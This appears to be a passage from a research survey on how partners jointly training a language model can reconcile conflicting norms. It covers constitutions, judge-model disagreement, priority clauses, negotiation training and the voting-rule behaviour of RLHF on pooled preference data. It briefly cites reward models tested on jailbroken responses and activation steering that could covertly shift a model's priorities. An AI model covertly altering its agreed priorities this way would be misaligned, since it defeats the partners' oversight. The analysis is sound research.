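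*BigScience* (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, 2022) describes how members drafted the charter in live meetings and written comments. Discussions of what a value meant became emotional, and many people took part only once there was a first draft to react to. The organisers put the final version to members in a questionnaire, which reached people who had no time for long ethical discussions but left less room to argue over individual points.

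The charter does not rank its values. It starts from value pluralism and draws on the Confucian idea of harmony, in which different parties coexist without becoming alike. It treats some values, such as inclusivity and openness, as lasting ends and others, such as interdisciplinarity, as means that members may replace. Members have a right to object to any value, though the charter does not specify what happens next.

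The members could leave this much open because no judge had to apply the charter to BLOOM's responses. The charter binds the project's contributors and guides its other documents. The uses of the model are covered by a licence and a model card, the technical description published with a model. *Stronger Together* (2023) explains that the charter states a value, the licence makes it explicit, and the technical documentation gives the specifications needed to honour it. A separate group took on the differences between national laws. The organisers' account, published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, describes a week in which legal scholars worked through questions from nine jurisdictions.

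The values in the BigScience charter influenced the model mostly through decisions about data, such as which languages to include. They did not determine how it answered contested questions. BigScience is good evidence that people from many institutions can agree on values to govern their own conduct, but weak evidence about a text used to label every disputed response. Its members also took part as researchers, not as delegates of states with laws to defend.

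### Judges that interpret the same text differently

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, tested how well published constitutions settle hard cases. They took 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations and had models write requests that set two of these values against each other. In one, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded, and another model scored how strongly each response favoured or opposed each value. At least two models disagreed significantly on over 220,000 of the more than 300,000 requests, and most of the models diverged substantially on more than 70,000.

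Those totals are weak evidence of how often constitutions fail in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the scenarios to be difficult. Models from different companies also train on different texts, so some divergence is expected. The five OpenAI models are a better test because they shared one published specification. By majority vote, three judge models found that all five violated it in 1.1% of a random sample of scenarios, and in 5.1% of the scenarios where the five disagreed strongly with one another. The specification itself may be at fault when five quite different responses all violate it.

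One of the contradictions they found has the same structure as an empty intersection, but within a single company's rules. The specification told models to assume that users have good intentions, and it also restricted dangerous information. When a request could serve either research or harm, a model violated the first principle by refusing and the second by answering.

The judge models also disagreed about which responses complied with the specification. Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each checked 5,000 responses against the full text. Claude flagged 48% as violations or doubtful cases, and the other two flagged about 36%. Pairs of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of responses. Fleiss' kappa for all three was 0.42, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

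In many of these disagreements, both judges' readings seem defensible. A parent asked for a home science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, and the model wrote one. The o3 judge accepted it because it contained no false statements, while Claude rejected it because leaving out established theories made it inaccurate. On a different response, about how banks assess loans, o3 was the stricter judge. It objected that the response lacked a disclaimer about financial advice, while Claude accepted it. Partners therefore can't correct for a judge by assuming it is always lenient.

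Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, studied single principles instead of a whole specification. Six models derived principles from three collections of human preference data, then decided which of two responses each principle favoured. When two different models both considered a principle relevant, they chose the same response about 72% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. A single model repeated its own earlier choice 80.5% of the time. Rerunning the same model therefore changed about a fifth of the choices, and using a different model added roughly eight percentage points of disagreement.

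Clifford and colleagues also compared two ways of combining principles. In one, a model read the whole list and picked a response. In the other, each principle counted as a separate vote, and the majority decided. The two methods agreed 73% of the time. Rewriting the principles to be clearer raised that to 78%, but agreement between different models rose only from 72% to 73%. They conclude that a constitution's effect depends on the system that applies it, so it is not yet a decision rule.

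They did not train any models on these judgements, and their principles summarise the tastes of chatbot users. Statutes have definitions and case law, which might produce more agreement. Still, OpenAI's specification is much more detailed than a list of thirty principles, and judges agreed about it roughly as often, though the two figures measure different things. Partners would be wise to negotiate the judge along with the text, including which model and version to use and how it should combine clauses. Each partner could also label a sample of disputed cases before training starts and check how often the judge's decisions differ from its labels.

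### Reversing a single priority clause

A more direct way to settle conflicts is to write down which value comes first. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (Che and Wu, 2026) tested clauses that do this on five open models with up to 14 billion parameters. In one request, a user wants to knock down a wasp nest above the front door without professional help. For this same request, one version of the clause tells the model to prevent harm even if the answer is less complete, and the reversed version tells it to be fully useful even at some risk. A separate model scores from 0 to 100 how well the response preserved each value.

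When honesty conflicted with the user's wellbeing, knowing which value the clause favoured was enough, in most of the models, to predict quite accurately whether a response would violate the clause. This predicted violations much less accurately for honesty against helpfulness and two other pairs. However, a model's violations can be predictable even if the clause has no effect on its behaviour. For example, a model that always puts honesty first will comply whenever the clause favours honesty and violate it whenever the clause favours wellbeing.

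The researchers' constitution puts one value ahead of the other in each of ten pairs. With no priority clause, Qwen2.5-7B leaned towards the other value in eight of those pairs on a small set of requests. It favoured users' autonomy over privacy by 71.5 points on a scale from −100 to 100. If partners leave out a priority because they can't agree on it, the starting model's existing priority will apply.

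Some conflicts may not need one value ranked above the other. When a request set two protective values against each other, such as fairness and privacy, fewer than half of the Qwen models' responses clearly favoured either. Che and Wu could also shift Qwen2.5-7B's trade-offs by adjusting its internal activity at one layer as it generated text. The average difference between the two opposite settings was 52.5 points. Anyone with the weights could use such a technique to change the model's priorities without changing the agreed text.

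These experiments used the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation, rather than training. A clause used in training affects behaviour less directly, because it works only through the judge's choices and competes with everything else in the data. The experiments also ranked values rather than the people who give instructions.

### Training models to negotiate

Partners might train a model to find compromises case by case instead of fixing priorities in advance. In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen3-14B. They generated 1,100 dilemmas, ranging from who should get a hospital's last ventilator to how to handle a colleague who takes credit for others' ideas. For each dilemma, they gave two copies of the model opposing personas, such as one committed to strict protocol and one to improvisation, and had them talk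 for up to seven rounds. An outside model, GPT-4o-mini, judged whether the copies had reached a concrete agreement and scored the solution from 0 to 5, with zero for no agreement. The researchers then trained one copy to produce more of the dialogue that led to high scores.

The model trained through negotiation resolved conflicts substantially better than the original, with no loss of general language ability. A model trained on the same objective without negotiation became worse at resolving conflicts, often giving abstract answers that didn't resolve the conflict at hand. Practicing negotiation seems to teach a model something that training on good answers alone doesn't.

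The scoring would be dangerous for a partner with binding norms, because the method ranks each dialogue against others on the same dilemma. Suppose seven of eight attempts end in agreements worth 4 points each, and the eighth scores 0 because one side refuses to break its law. The method subtracts the average, 3.5, from each score and divides by the spread, which gives each agreement a training signal of about +0.4 and the refusal about −2.6. Even an unlawful compromise worth 1 point would do better than the refusal. Over many dilemmas, the model would learn to treat every position as negotiable. The partners could fix this by giving credit for justified refusals, but they would first have to decide which refusals are justified.

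The score also has values built into it, because it measures "Collective Agency", the researchers' own objective, which combines knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. The model could therefore steer two partners who bargain through it towards compromises that suit a third party's idea of a good outcome. Both negotiators were also copies of one model with assigned personas. Two states would have real interests and different information, and each could walk away.

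### Whether some rules should be beyond negotiation

If almost everything is negotiable, partners may want a floor, a set of minimum standards that no agreement can override. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue for a floor of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Competence is the goal, and the other three limit how a model may pursue it. Beyond these standards, a model may adapt to local customs and to real differences in values, such as how much weight to give family or economic growth.

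Kazeev and Phan mainly argue that a model faithful to people's preferences would help preserve practices those people want to escape. Some of their evidence is weak. Large majorities in several Arab countries report that personal connections often get people jobs, but this doesn't show that they approve of the practice. A better example is that fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon say that taking a bribe at work is never justifiable. Kazeev and Phan also think that negotiation can't solve the problem, because if the parties hold values that violate the floor, a fair procedure may just legitimize those values.

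Zhi-Xuan and colleagues defend the approach criticised above. They call it contractualist, meaning that a norm gets its authority from an agreement that people with different values could all accept. In the more demanding version they favour, developers should be able to justify an AI system's standards to each person with a stake in it, on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. The standards would depend on the system's role, so a self-driving car would follow different rules from an assistant. They argue that people will agree on such rules more easily than on a single scale for ranking every outcome. Self-interested parties also have a reason to keep to an arrangement that benefits them all.

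Kazeev and Phan argue that setting the floor requires no new authority. They say that benchmarks, audits and safety institutes already govern it in practice, and that developers should publish each version with reasons and let affected communities, researchers and regulators challenge it. They grant that their choice of standards comes from a particular tradition, but argue that accuracy can be checked against reality and competence against results, whereas a norm about gender roles can only be settled by adding up opinions. To the objection that this is undemocratic, they answer that majorities have often endorsed discrimination, so a legitimate process doesn't guarantee a good norm.

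The contractualists argue that choosing the standards is itself a use of power. A developer that claims to act for everyone still answers to its investors and its own government, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn of "a tyranny of creator values". They want the people affected to set the minimum standards through institutions with legitimate authority over AI, though they admit that many of these institutions don't exist yet. Where the parties can't agree, a system could follow the norms they would hypothetically have agreed to. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) develops a related idea, in which a model uses approximations that need fewer resources when working out the ideal agreement would take too many. Each party can run its own system if that system has little effect on outsiders. For systems with large effects, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope that the parties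 will at least negotiate minimal safety standards.

Both sides accept minimum standards but disagree about who may change them. The case for an external minimum standard seems strong for factual accuracy, since partners can test a model's forecasts against events without first agreeing on values. Lawfulness is much harder. Kazeev and Phan use the term to mean that rules apply predictably to everyone, which doesn't settle whose law a model should follow when two states' laws conflict. Their general fallback is refusal, which they say satisfies every constraint, but it would violate a law like Bank B's, under which silence is the offence. They also consider laws that force a model to assert falsehoods, and conclude that the developer must obey or leave the market. For a partner in joint training, leaving would mean withdrawing from the shared model or splitting it.

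Contractualism has its own difficulty with states, because a state cannot defend itself in court by citing a hypothetical bargain, any more than by showing that it was outvoted. The negotiation may also leave out the people with the most at stake. Three allies could agree on every clause of a targeting model's constitution without consulting any of the civilians who live near the targets.

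## What preference training does when partners' data disagree

Partners who can't agree on a written set of norms can still pool their preference data. Training on the pooled data resolves their disagreements arithmetically, in effect applying a voting rule that the partners may never have discussed.

### How pooled judgements become one score

To fit a reward model with the Bradley-Terry formula, developers look for the scores that make the recorded judgements as likely as possible. In practice they minimise a loss, summed over all comparisons:

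$$\mathcal{L}(R) = -\sum \ln \sigma\big(R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_l)\big).$$

A comparison adds little to the loss if the winner already scores far above the loser, and a lot if the winner scores below the loser. Neither the formula nor the loss identifies who made the comparison. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but is not an input to the reward model. When partners pool their data, each partner's law becomes hidden context.

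Suppose two partners compare a refusal with an answer to the same kind of request. Partner A supplies 7,000 comparisons, all favouring the refusal, and Partner B supplies 3,000, all favouring the answer. If $d$ is the refusal's lead in score, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(d) = -7000 \ln \sigma(d) - 3000 \ln \sigma(-d).$$

The loss is smallest when $\sigma(d) = 0.7$, which gives $d = \ln(7/3)$, or about 0.85. The reward model therefore fits the pooled proportion. It would have learned the same score from 10,000 undecided people who each leaned 70% towards refusing, although here neither partner is undecided.

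RLHF then multiplies the model's odds of refusing by $e^{d/\beta}$, which equals $(7/3)^{1/\beta}$. If the model starts out equally likely to refuse or answer, it ends at 7 to 3 in favour of refusing when $\beta = 1$. When $\beta = 0.1$, it ends at about 4,800 to 1, and Partner B's 3,000 judgements have almost no visible effect. A narrower split of 5,500 comparisons to 4,500 shifts the odds less, to about 7 to 1 when $\beta = 0.1$.

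Data volume thus works as voting power, and a partner may have more data only because it has more staff or cheaper annotators. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that RLHF on anonymous data has the same average effect as drawing one labeller at random for each request and following that person's choice. Each labeller's chance of being drawn equals their share of the labels on that request. So a partner with little data overall can still decide how the model responds on a subject where it supplied nearly all the comparisons. The proof assumes that people's preferences are a weighted sum of fixed features of the responses, and that users make the same mix of requests as in the training data. The result fits the 7-to-3 outcome but not the 4,800-to-1 outcome, where a weak KL penalty magnifies the fitted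 scores.

The partners could cancel the difference in volume by giving each of A's comparisons a weight of 3/7. The two sides would then balance, and the model would keep whatever odds it started with. To do this, the partners would need a record of who supplied each comparison and would have to agree that equal influence is right. Even if they never discuss weights, combining their judgements into one reward signal weights them implicitly, as *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) points out.

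Some developers discard the minority's votes even earlier, before training. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reports that many prominent projects take a majority vote among annotators on each pair and train only on the winner, treating the other votes as noise. That makes sense when annotators are all trying to answer the same question and some make mistakes, but Partner B's annotators have correctly applied a different law. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* distinguishes annotators whose judgments serve as evidence from those who have authority over the outcome. Partners with binding norms belong in the second group. The paper warns designers against mixing methods suited to different roles.

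### Why the reward follows a Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with more than two possible responses, the reward model's fitted scores rank the responses in the same order as their Borda counts. Borda count is an eighteenth-century voting rule that gives an option one point for every other option that a voter ranks below it, then adds up the points from all voters. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying identity to Zermelo and give a short proof.

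At the lowest possible loss, no small change to the score of a response $y$ can improve the fit. This is true only if

$$\operatorname{avg}_{z}\, \sigma\big(R(y) - R(z)\big) = \operatorname{avg}_{z}\, P(y \succ z),$$

where $z$ runs over the responses that annotators compared with $y$. The right-hand side is the share of comparisons that $y$ actually wins, which is its Borda count on a scale from 0 to 1. The left-hand side is the share that the reward model predicts, and it rises with $R(y)$. A response with a higher Borda count must therefore have a higher score.

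The theorem holds when developers draw the pairs uniformly at random, have unlimited data, and use a reward model that can give each response any score. In practice, training doesn't fully meet any of these conditions, so Borda count is best understood as the rule it approximates.

Borda count favours responses that many people find acceptable over responses that some love and others reject. This may suit partners who want a compromise, but it does not protect a partner that prohibits certain responses. If six partners rank a response first and the seventh ranks it last because that partner's law forbids it, the response still gets a very high count.

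The count also doesn't reflect how much is at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. For a minority, that information determines whether they can afford to go. The majority wins nearly every comparison, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out, even though including it would do more good on average.

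More data of the same kind would not help. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that uses only anonymous comparisons, and always gives the same output for the same data, can rank responses by average benefit in every case. A partner's comparison based on a criminal statute therefore counts the same as one based on a mild taste in house style. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that giving the most weight to the strongest preferences could be dangerous too.

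### Pooling two sets of instructions

Most experiments on disagreement use annotators who happen to have different tastes. An experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues is closer to joint training because its two groups of annotators applied different written standards. The researchers used a public Anthropic dataset in which half of the comparisons reward the more helpful and honest response and the other half reward the less harmful one. They trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested the models on pairs containing a safe response and a "jailbroken" one, meaning harmful text that a user had extracted with a trick prompt.

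| Training comparisons | Scored the jailbroken response higher | Identified the more helpful response to a harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |

If the harmlessness standard had been one partner's law, pooling the data would have made the reward model favour a breach of that law almost seven times as often. The other partner would have lost about four percentage points of accuracy. Both partners contributed the same amount of data, so equal contributions don't guarantee equal losses.

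Siththaranjan and colleagues also tried a reward model that gives each response a range of possible scores. The range is wide where the training data conflict, so it can warn that a pool contains more than one standard. They ranked responses by the bottom of the range so that a strong objection from either group would count heavily. This resembles the strictest-rule approach, but it needs no record of who made each judgement. In the best version, the rate of favouring jailbroken responses fell to 13.4%, still more than three times the rate for the model trained on harmlessness alone. Accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%.

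These percentages describe reward models, since the researchers did not train a chatbot with them. One company also wrote both sets of instructions. Two states' laws might overlap more than helpfulness and harmlessness do, or they might conflict more directly.

### How an unwanted option can change the winner

The result of a Borda count depends on which options are included. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with five people choosing a colour. Two rank the colours red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green.

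| | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points from the two voters | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Points from the three voters | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Total | **7** | 6 | 2 |

Red wins although three of the five people put blue first. If green is removed, blue beats red by three votes to two. Including green changes the winner, even though all five people prefer red to it, because it adds more wins for red than for blue.

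The same reversal appears in the fitted rewards, even though no voter's preferences change. With only red and blue, blue leads by $\ln(3/2)$, or about 0.41. With green included and every pair compared equally often, red leads blue by about 0.31. Starting from even odds with $\beta = 0.1$, RLHF would make blue 58 times as likely as red in the first case, and red 21 times as likely as blue in the second.

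Maura-Rivero and colleagues confirmed the reversal by training Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, on 2,048 simulated comparisons. RLHF gave almost all the probability to red when there were three colours and to blue when there were two.

A partner could therefore influence a shared model without casting more votes, by choosing which responses the annotators compare. In this example, red wins if green makes up more than a fifth of the candidate responses (with the rest split equally between red and blue), and blue wins if green makes up less. Language models make such shifts easy because they produce many paraphrases of the same answer, and each paraphrase counts as a separate option. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses with many near-duplicates. It works if someone first decides how to measure the similarity between responses. That decision matters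 for legal norms, because two nearly identical answers can differ by a single "not" that makes one lawful and the other unlawful.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports a more reassuring result, a proof by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF does follow majority preferences if each pair of responses has only one labeller. That assumption failed in the colour experiment, where each of the three pairs came up hundreds of times with different voters. It may hold more often for long responses, where annotators rarely see the same pair twice. Partners who ask all their teams to label the same disputed cases are taking an otherwise sensible precaution, but they would violate the assumption for those cases.

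### Arrow's theorem and its limits

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no voting rule is free of all such defects. His theorem concerns rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues set out his requirements in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024). The rule must handle any combination of individual rankings and always produce a complete and consistent group ranking. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group must too. The group's ranking of two options must also depend only on how individuals rank those two, a condition known as independence of irrelevant alternatives. The only rules that meet all these requirements are dictatorships.

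Borda count avoids dictatorship by giving up independence, which is why green could determine the choice between red and blue. Other rules avoid dictatorship in different ways, and each can pick a different winner from the same rankings. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and options A, B and C. Four voters rank them ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA. C wins under Borda count. A wins under instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places. B wins under ranked pairs, which starts from the head-to-head majorities and drops the weakest when they form a cycle. So even if partners fully disclose their preferences and agree to put them to a vote, the outcome may still depend on which voting rule they use.

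*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) compares elections with RLHF. In both, people disagree and a procedure has to produce one result. But an election has a short, fixed list of candidates, and each voter can rank all of them. In RLHF the possible responses are practically unlimited, each annotator compares only a few, and nobody controls which annotators see which responses. An election also ends with a winner, while a reward model has to score responses that no annotator has seen. Dai and Fleisig therefore restate the usual requirements for voting rules to cover unseen responses and people outside the sample. They also caution against taking Arrow's theorem to mean that public input is hopeless, since which requirements matter depends on the decision.

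Partners resemble Arrow's voters more than crowdworkers do, because they are few, everyone knows who they are, and each could judge every case in an agreed test set. But they fit his theory less well in another way, because rankings express preferences, while norms divide responses into permitted and forbidden. If a partner ranks a forbidden response third out of ten, the ranking doesn't show that the partner forbids it.

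### When every partner agrees but the reward does not

A partner might accept losing some votes but still expect the model to respect judgements that everybody shares. Under this requirement, called unanimity, if all partners prefer one response to another, the reward model should score the preferred response higher. Ideal Borda scoring meets the requirement, but Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that a reward model can violate it when the model has to score responses by their features and can't give each one any score it likes.

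A small example based on their construction shows how. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of two features, detail and caution, both measured from a standard answer at zero. Partner 1, which supplies most of the comparisons, values detail and caution equally. Partner 2 dislikes detail and is indifferent to caution. The annotators compare three responses:

| Response | Detail | Caution | Value to Partner 1 | Value to Partner 2 |
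|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Standard | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The partners rank these three responses in opposite orders. The scores that best fit such data are evenly spaced, and the long response scores highest because Partner 1 has more comparisons. The scores can be evenly spaced only if all the weight goes to detail and none to caution.

A fourth response has slightly less detail than the standard answer (−0.1) and more caution (0.2). Both partners value it at 0.1, so both prefer it to the standard answer, but the reward model scores it lower because it has less detail. Ge and colleagues show that this can happen even when the training data include the comparison everyone agrees on. Their proof covers a wide class of loss functions, including the Bradley-Terry loss.

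They also designed a rule that avoids the problem. It is based on how many head-to-head majority votes each response wins, and it must respect unanimous preferences. However, it replaces the usual method of training a reward model by minimising a loss, which developers have good practical reasons to keep.

In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) looked for a remedy within ordinary training. They treat the principles of a constitution as the voters, so when unanimity fails, a response can earn a higher reward than one that is more helpful and less toxic. Unanimity can still fail with more flexible reward models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width from two units up and suitably limited weights. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture the same for transformers, the networks behind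 current language models.

Changing the data worked better. The proposed explanation is that a reward model has something like a limited capacity for separating responses, and uses most of it on the differences that are most common or largest in the comparisons. If the comparisons cover every kind of difference equally, and all differences are the same size, a linear reward model always respects unanimity. If the sizes vary, unanimity can fail even with equal coverage. No real dataset is this even, but the result gives partners a reason to care about which comparisons they collect as well as how many. They could also set aside pairs on which they all agree, perhaps because every partner's law forbids one of the two responses, and check that the reward model ranks those pairs correctly.

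Even with ideal data, preference training does not guarantee that the reward follows the majority's preferences. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is a defect. If the reward always had to follow the majority, a shift from 49% to 51% of the votes would entirely replace one side's preferences with the other's.

### How much the average partner can lose

Another way to judge preference training is by its average benefit to the people whose judgements it uses. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure this with distortion, which is the best average benefit any model could achieve divided by the trained model's average benefit, in the worst case. A distortion of 1 would be perfect, and a distortion of 3 means that people could get as little as a third of the available benefit.

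The results depend on how sharply people's choices respond to a difference in benefit. Call this sharpness $s$, where each person's benefit from a response lies between 0 and 1. At $s = 5$, a person choosing between the worst and best possible responses picks the best one 99.3% of the time. If each person contributes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{s}{2} \cdot \frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}},$$

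which is about 2.5 at $s = 5$. RLHF's guarantee is worse than this even without a KL penalty, though never worse than the square of the same expression, about 6.4.

Some loss is unavoidable because a small minority may get the full benefit from one response and none from the others, while a large majority gets a tiny benefit from every response except that one. If the groups are the right sizes, every comparison splits 50 to 50. The data then look the same as if everyone were indifferent, so no method can tell which response matters so much to the minority.

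RLHF can do much worse when the model is limited in how far it may move from its starting point. In Gölz and colleagues' example, most comparisons involve a popular response that the starting model almost never produces. The reward model fits those comparisons well but poorly fits the relevant comparison, between the two responses that the model does produce. The worst-case distortion then grows exponentially with $s$. The same could happen in joint training if one partner's comparisons came from a very different model.

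Real disagreements seem to be milder than the worst cases. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested several aggregation rules on human choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses. In theory, following a randomly chosen participant can be arbitrarily bad, but in these tests it lost only a limited share of the best achievable total. Averages can still hide serious losses. Among 2,387 people who had compared chatbot responses, RLHF left some worse off than a model that chose at random would have.

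Partners have an advantage over the anonymous users in these proofs because they can attach their names to their data. Halpern and colleagues report that even two linked comparisons per person can, under some conditions, reveal what kinds of preferences exist in a population. The strength of those preferences is still hard to measure. The Bradley-Terry model estimates it from how consistently people choose, on the assumption that people who choose the same way 99% of the time care more than people who do so 60% of the time. But annotators applying a clear legal rule will be as consistent about a trivial breach as about a grave one.

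### Lotteries and legal rules

Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose replacing Borda count with maximal lotteries, which assign probabilities to the options instead of picking one. To find a maximal lottery, take each pair of options $a$ and $b$ and record the margin $M_{ab}$, the number of people who prefer $a$ to $b$ minus the number who prefer $b$ to $a$. A lottery $p$ is maximal if no other lottery $q$ would beat it on average:

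$$p^{\top} M q \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } q.$$

The maximal lottery gives a probability of 1 to an option that beats every other head to head. In the colour example that option is blue, with or without green. The lottery spreads probability across options only when majorities form a cycle, as they do with the 23 voters above, where A beats B by one vote, B beats C by three and C beats A by seven. It then chooses A with probability 3/11, B with 7/11 and C with 1/11, so that none of the three has an average advantage over the lottery.

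A maximal lottery can be approximated without listing every possible response. Nash learning from human feedback trains a model to produce responses that people prefer to those of any competing model, in practice by training it against its own output. Maura-Rivero and colleagues proved that the result approximates a maximal lottery. When they trained Gemma with a method of this kind, it chose blue with near certainty whether or not green was available. When preferences formed a perfect three-way cycle, it chose each colour about a third of the time, while RLHF settled on one colour arbitrarily. Gölz and colleagues found that Nash learning also achieves the best possible distortion, even with a limit on how far the model may move. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) notes that this guarantee covers the whole population but not subgroups, so it does not cover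 a single partner.

For a partner in the minority, a maximal lottery can be worse than RLHF. In the example with 7,000 and 3,000 comparisons, refusal wins the only head-to-head vote, so the lottery gives it a probability of 1. A model trained with RLHF at $\beta = 1$ would answer three times in ten. A maximal lottery splits probability only among options within a cycle.

Guaranteeing each partner a share of the responses might be better for matters of opinion. Conitzer and colleagues argue that always giving the same answer to a controversial question can be unfair, because any one answer leaves out considerations that matter to one side. A legal rule, however, applies to each case separately. Suppose Partner A's law forbids an answer and Partner B's law requires one. A model that refuses 70% of the time breaks A's law in 30% of cases and B's in the other 70%. Every response is unlawful for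 one partner, and changing the refusal rate only changes how the breaches are divided between them. After ten requests, the chance that the model has broken A's law at least once is about 97%.

At odds of 4,800 to 1 against, a widely used model would still give the forbidden answer about 200 times in a million such requests. A rate that low would also be hard to verify. A partner would need about 14,000 trials without a forbidden answer to be 95% confident that the true rate was no higher.

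Choosing responses at random is easier to defend if the partners first exclude every response that any of their norms forbids. In the earlier example of three banks, the assistant could lawfully either refuse to split a transfer or split it and add a warning, so choosing between them at random would not break any bank's transfer rules. But two customers who made the same request could get different answers, and a bank might then have to justify the difference under equal-treatment laws.

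## Weighing partners' interests by sums, worst-off rules and bargaining

Partners who don't want their disagreements settled by pooling data can keep their comparisons separate, train one reward model each, and decide openly how to combine the scores. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) illustrate the benefit with a small example in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*. Half of a population scores responses A, B and C at 1, ½ and 0, while the other half scores them at 0, ½ and 1. Pooling turns every comparison into a tie, so a single reward model can't identify B as the compromise and may score A or C higher by accident. Two separate reward models preserve the information that B gives everyone ½, while A and C each give half the population 0.

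Training a separate reward model for each partner takes more data. Zhong and colleagues reduce the amount needed by giving the models a shared way of describing responses, so that a partner with few comparisons benefits from everyone else's. They take as given who the parties are, how much each one counts and which preferences are admissible, all of which real partners would have to negotiate.

### Rules for combining separate scores

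A policy is one way the model could behave across all requests. Let $V_i(\pi)$ be the average score that partner $i$'s reward model gives to policy $\pi$. The simplest rule picks the policy with the highest weighted sum,

$$\sum_i w_i V_i(\pi),$$

where the weights $w_i$ are at least zero and add up to 1. Partners can fix the weights in advance, or adjust them during training as some federated experiments do. Under this rule, a large gain for one partner can outweigh losses for all the others.

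The minimum rule picks the policy that maximises $\min_i V_i(\pi)$, the value to the partner who does worst. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applies this rule to language models. At each step, its algorithm finds the group whose reward model currently gives the lowest score and trains the language model to raise that score. In the paper's larger experiments, the base model was Tulu2-7B, and GPT-4 simulated annotators from two groups with different preferences. When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, a single reward model predicted the majority's choices 72% of the time and the minority's 42%, which is worse than guessing. Judged by the minority's preferences, a model trained on such a reward beat the original Tulu model in 45% of comparisons, averaged over three pairs of groups. The minimum rule raised that to 57% and left the majority no worse off (57%, against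 55% with the single reward).

The tests used only 50 prompts, so small differences mean little. The groups' wishes may also have been easy to reconcile. In a smaller experiment with GPT-2, the majority wanted positive film reviews and the minority wanted short ones, and a review can be both. The results don't show what happens when one group forbids what the other wants. *MPO* (2025) warns that training on weighted sums or minimums can be unstable, and can take a lot of compute because it needs several reward models.

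Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, describe a family of rules that connects these two. If $r_i$ is partner $i$'s score for a single response and there are $N$ partners, the combined score is

$$\mathrm{Agg}_\alpha(r_1,\dots,r_N) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i e^{\alpha r_i}\Big).$$

This approaches the minimum as $\alpha$ falls towards minus infinity and becomes the plain average at $\alpha = 0$. As $\alpha$ grows, it approaches the maximum, which depends only on the happiest partner.

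Park and colleagues combine the scores of each response, whereas Chakraborty and colleagues compare averages over many requests. The difference matters when norms are binding. Suppose a model's responses score 10 for Partner 1 and 0 for Partner 2 on half of all requests, and the reverse on the other half. Both partners average 5, so the minimum of the averages is 5, but one partner gets 0 on every request. If a 0 means that the response breaks that partner's law, a good average does not excuse the breach.

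The last rule comes from the mathematician John Nash, who studied bargaining in 1950. Each partner has a fallback $d_i$, the score it expects if the partners reach no agreement, perhaps from training a model alone. The Nash rule considers policies that leave nobody below their fallback, and picks the one with the highest product of gains:

$$\prod_i \big(V_i(\pi) - d_i\big).$$

### Three policies under each rule

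Suppose two partners must choose among three versions of a shared model. Version X scores 10 for Partner 1 and 2 for Partner 2. Version Y scores 6 and 5, and version Z scores 5.2 for both.

| Rule | X (10, 2) | Y (6, 5) | Z (5.2, 5.2) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, equal weights | **12** | 11 | 10.4 | X |
| Minimum | 2 | 5 | **5.2** | Z |
| Nash product, fallback (0, 0) | 20 | **30** | 27.04 | Y |
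| Nash product, fallback (5, 0) | **10** | 5 | 1.04 | X |

Park and colleagues' family of aggregation rules selects X when $\alpha$ is above about −0.06, Z when $\alpha$ is below about −3.3, and Y in between. So two partners who agree on every score may still disagree about which version is fair.

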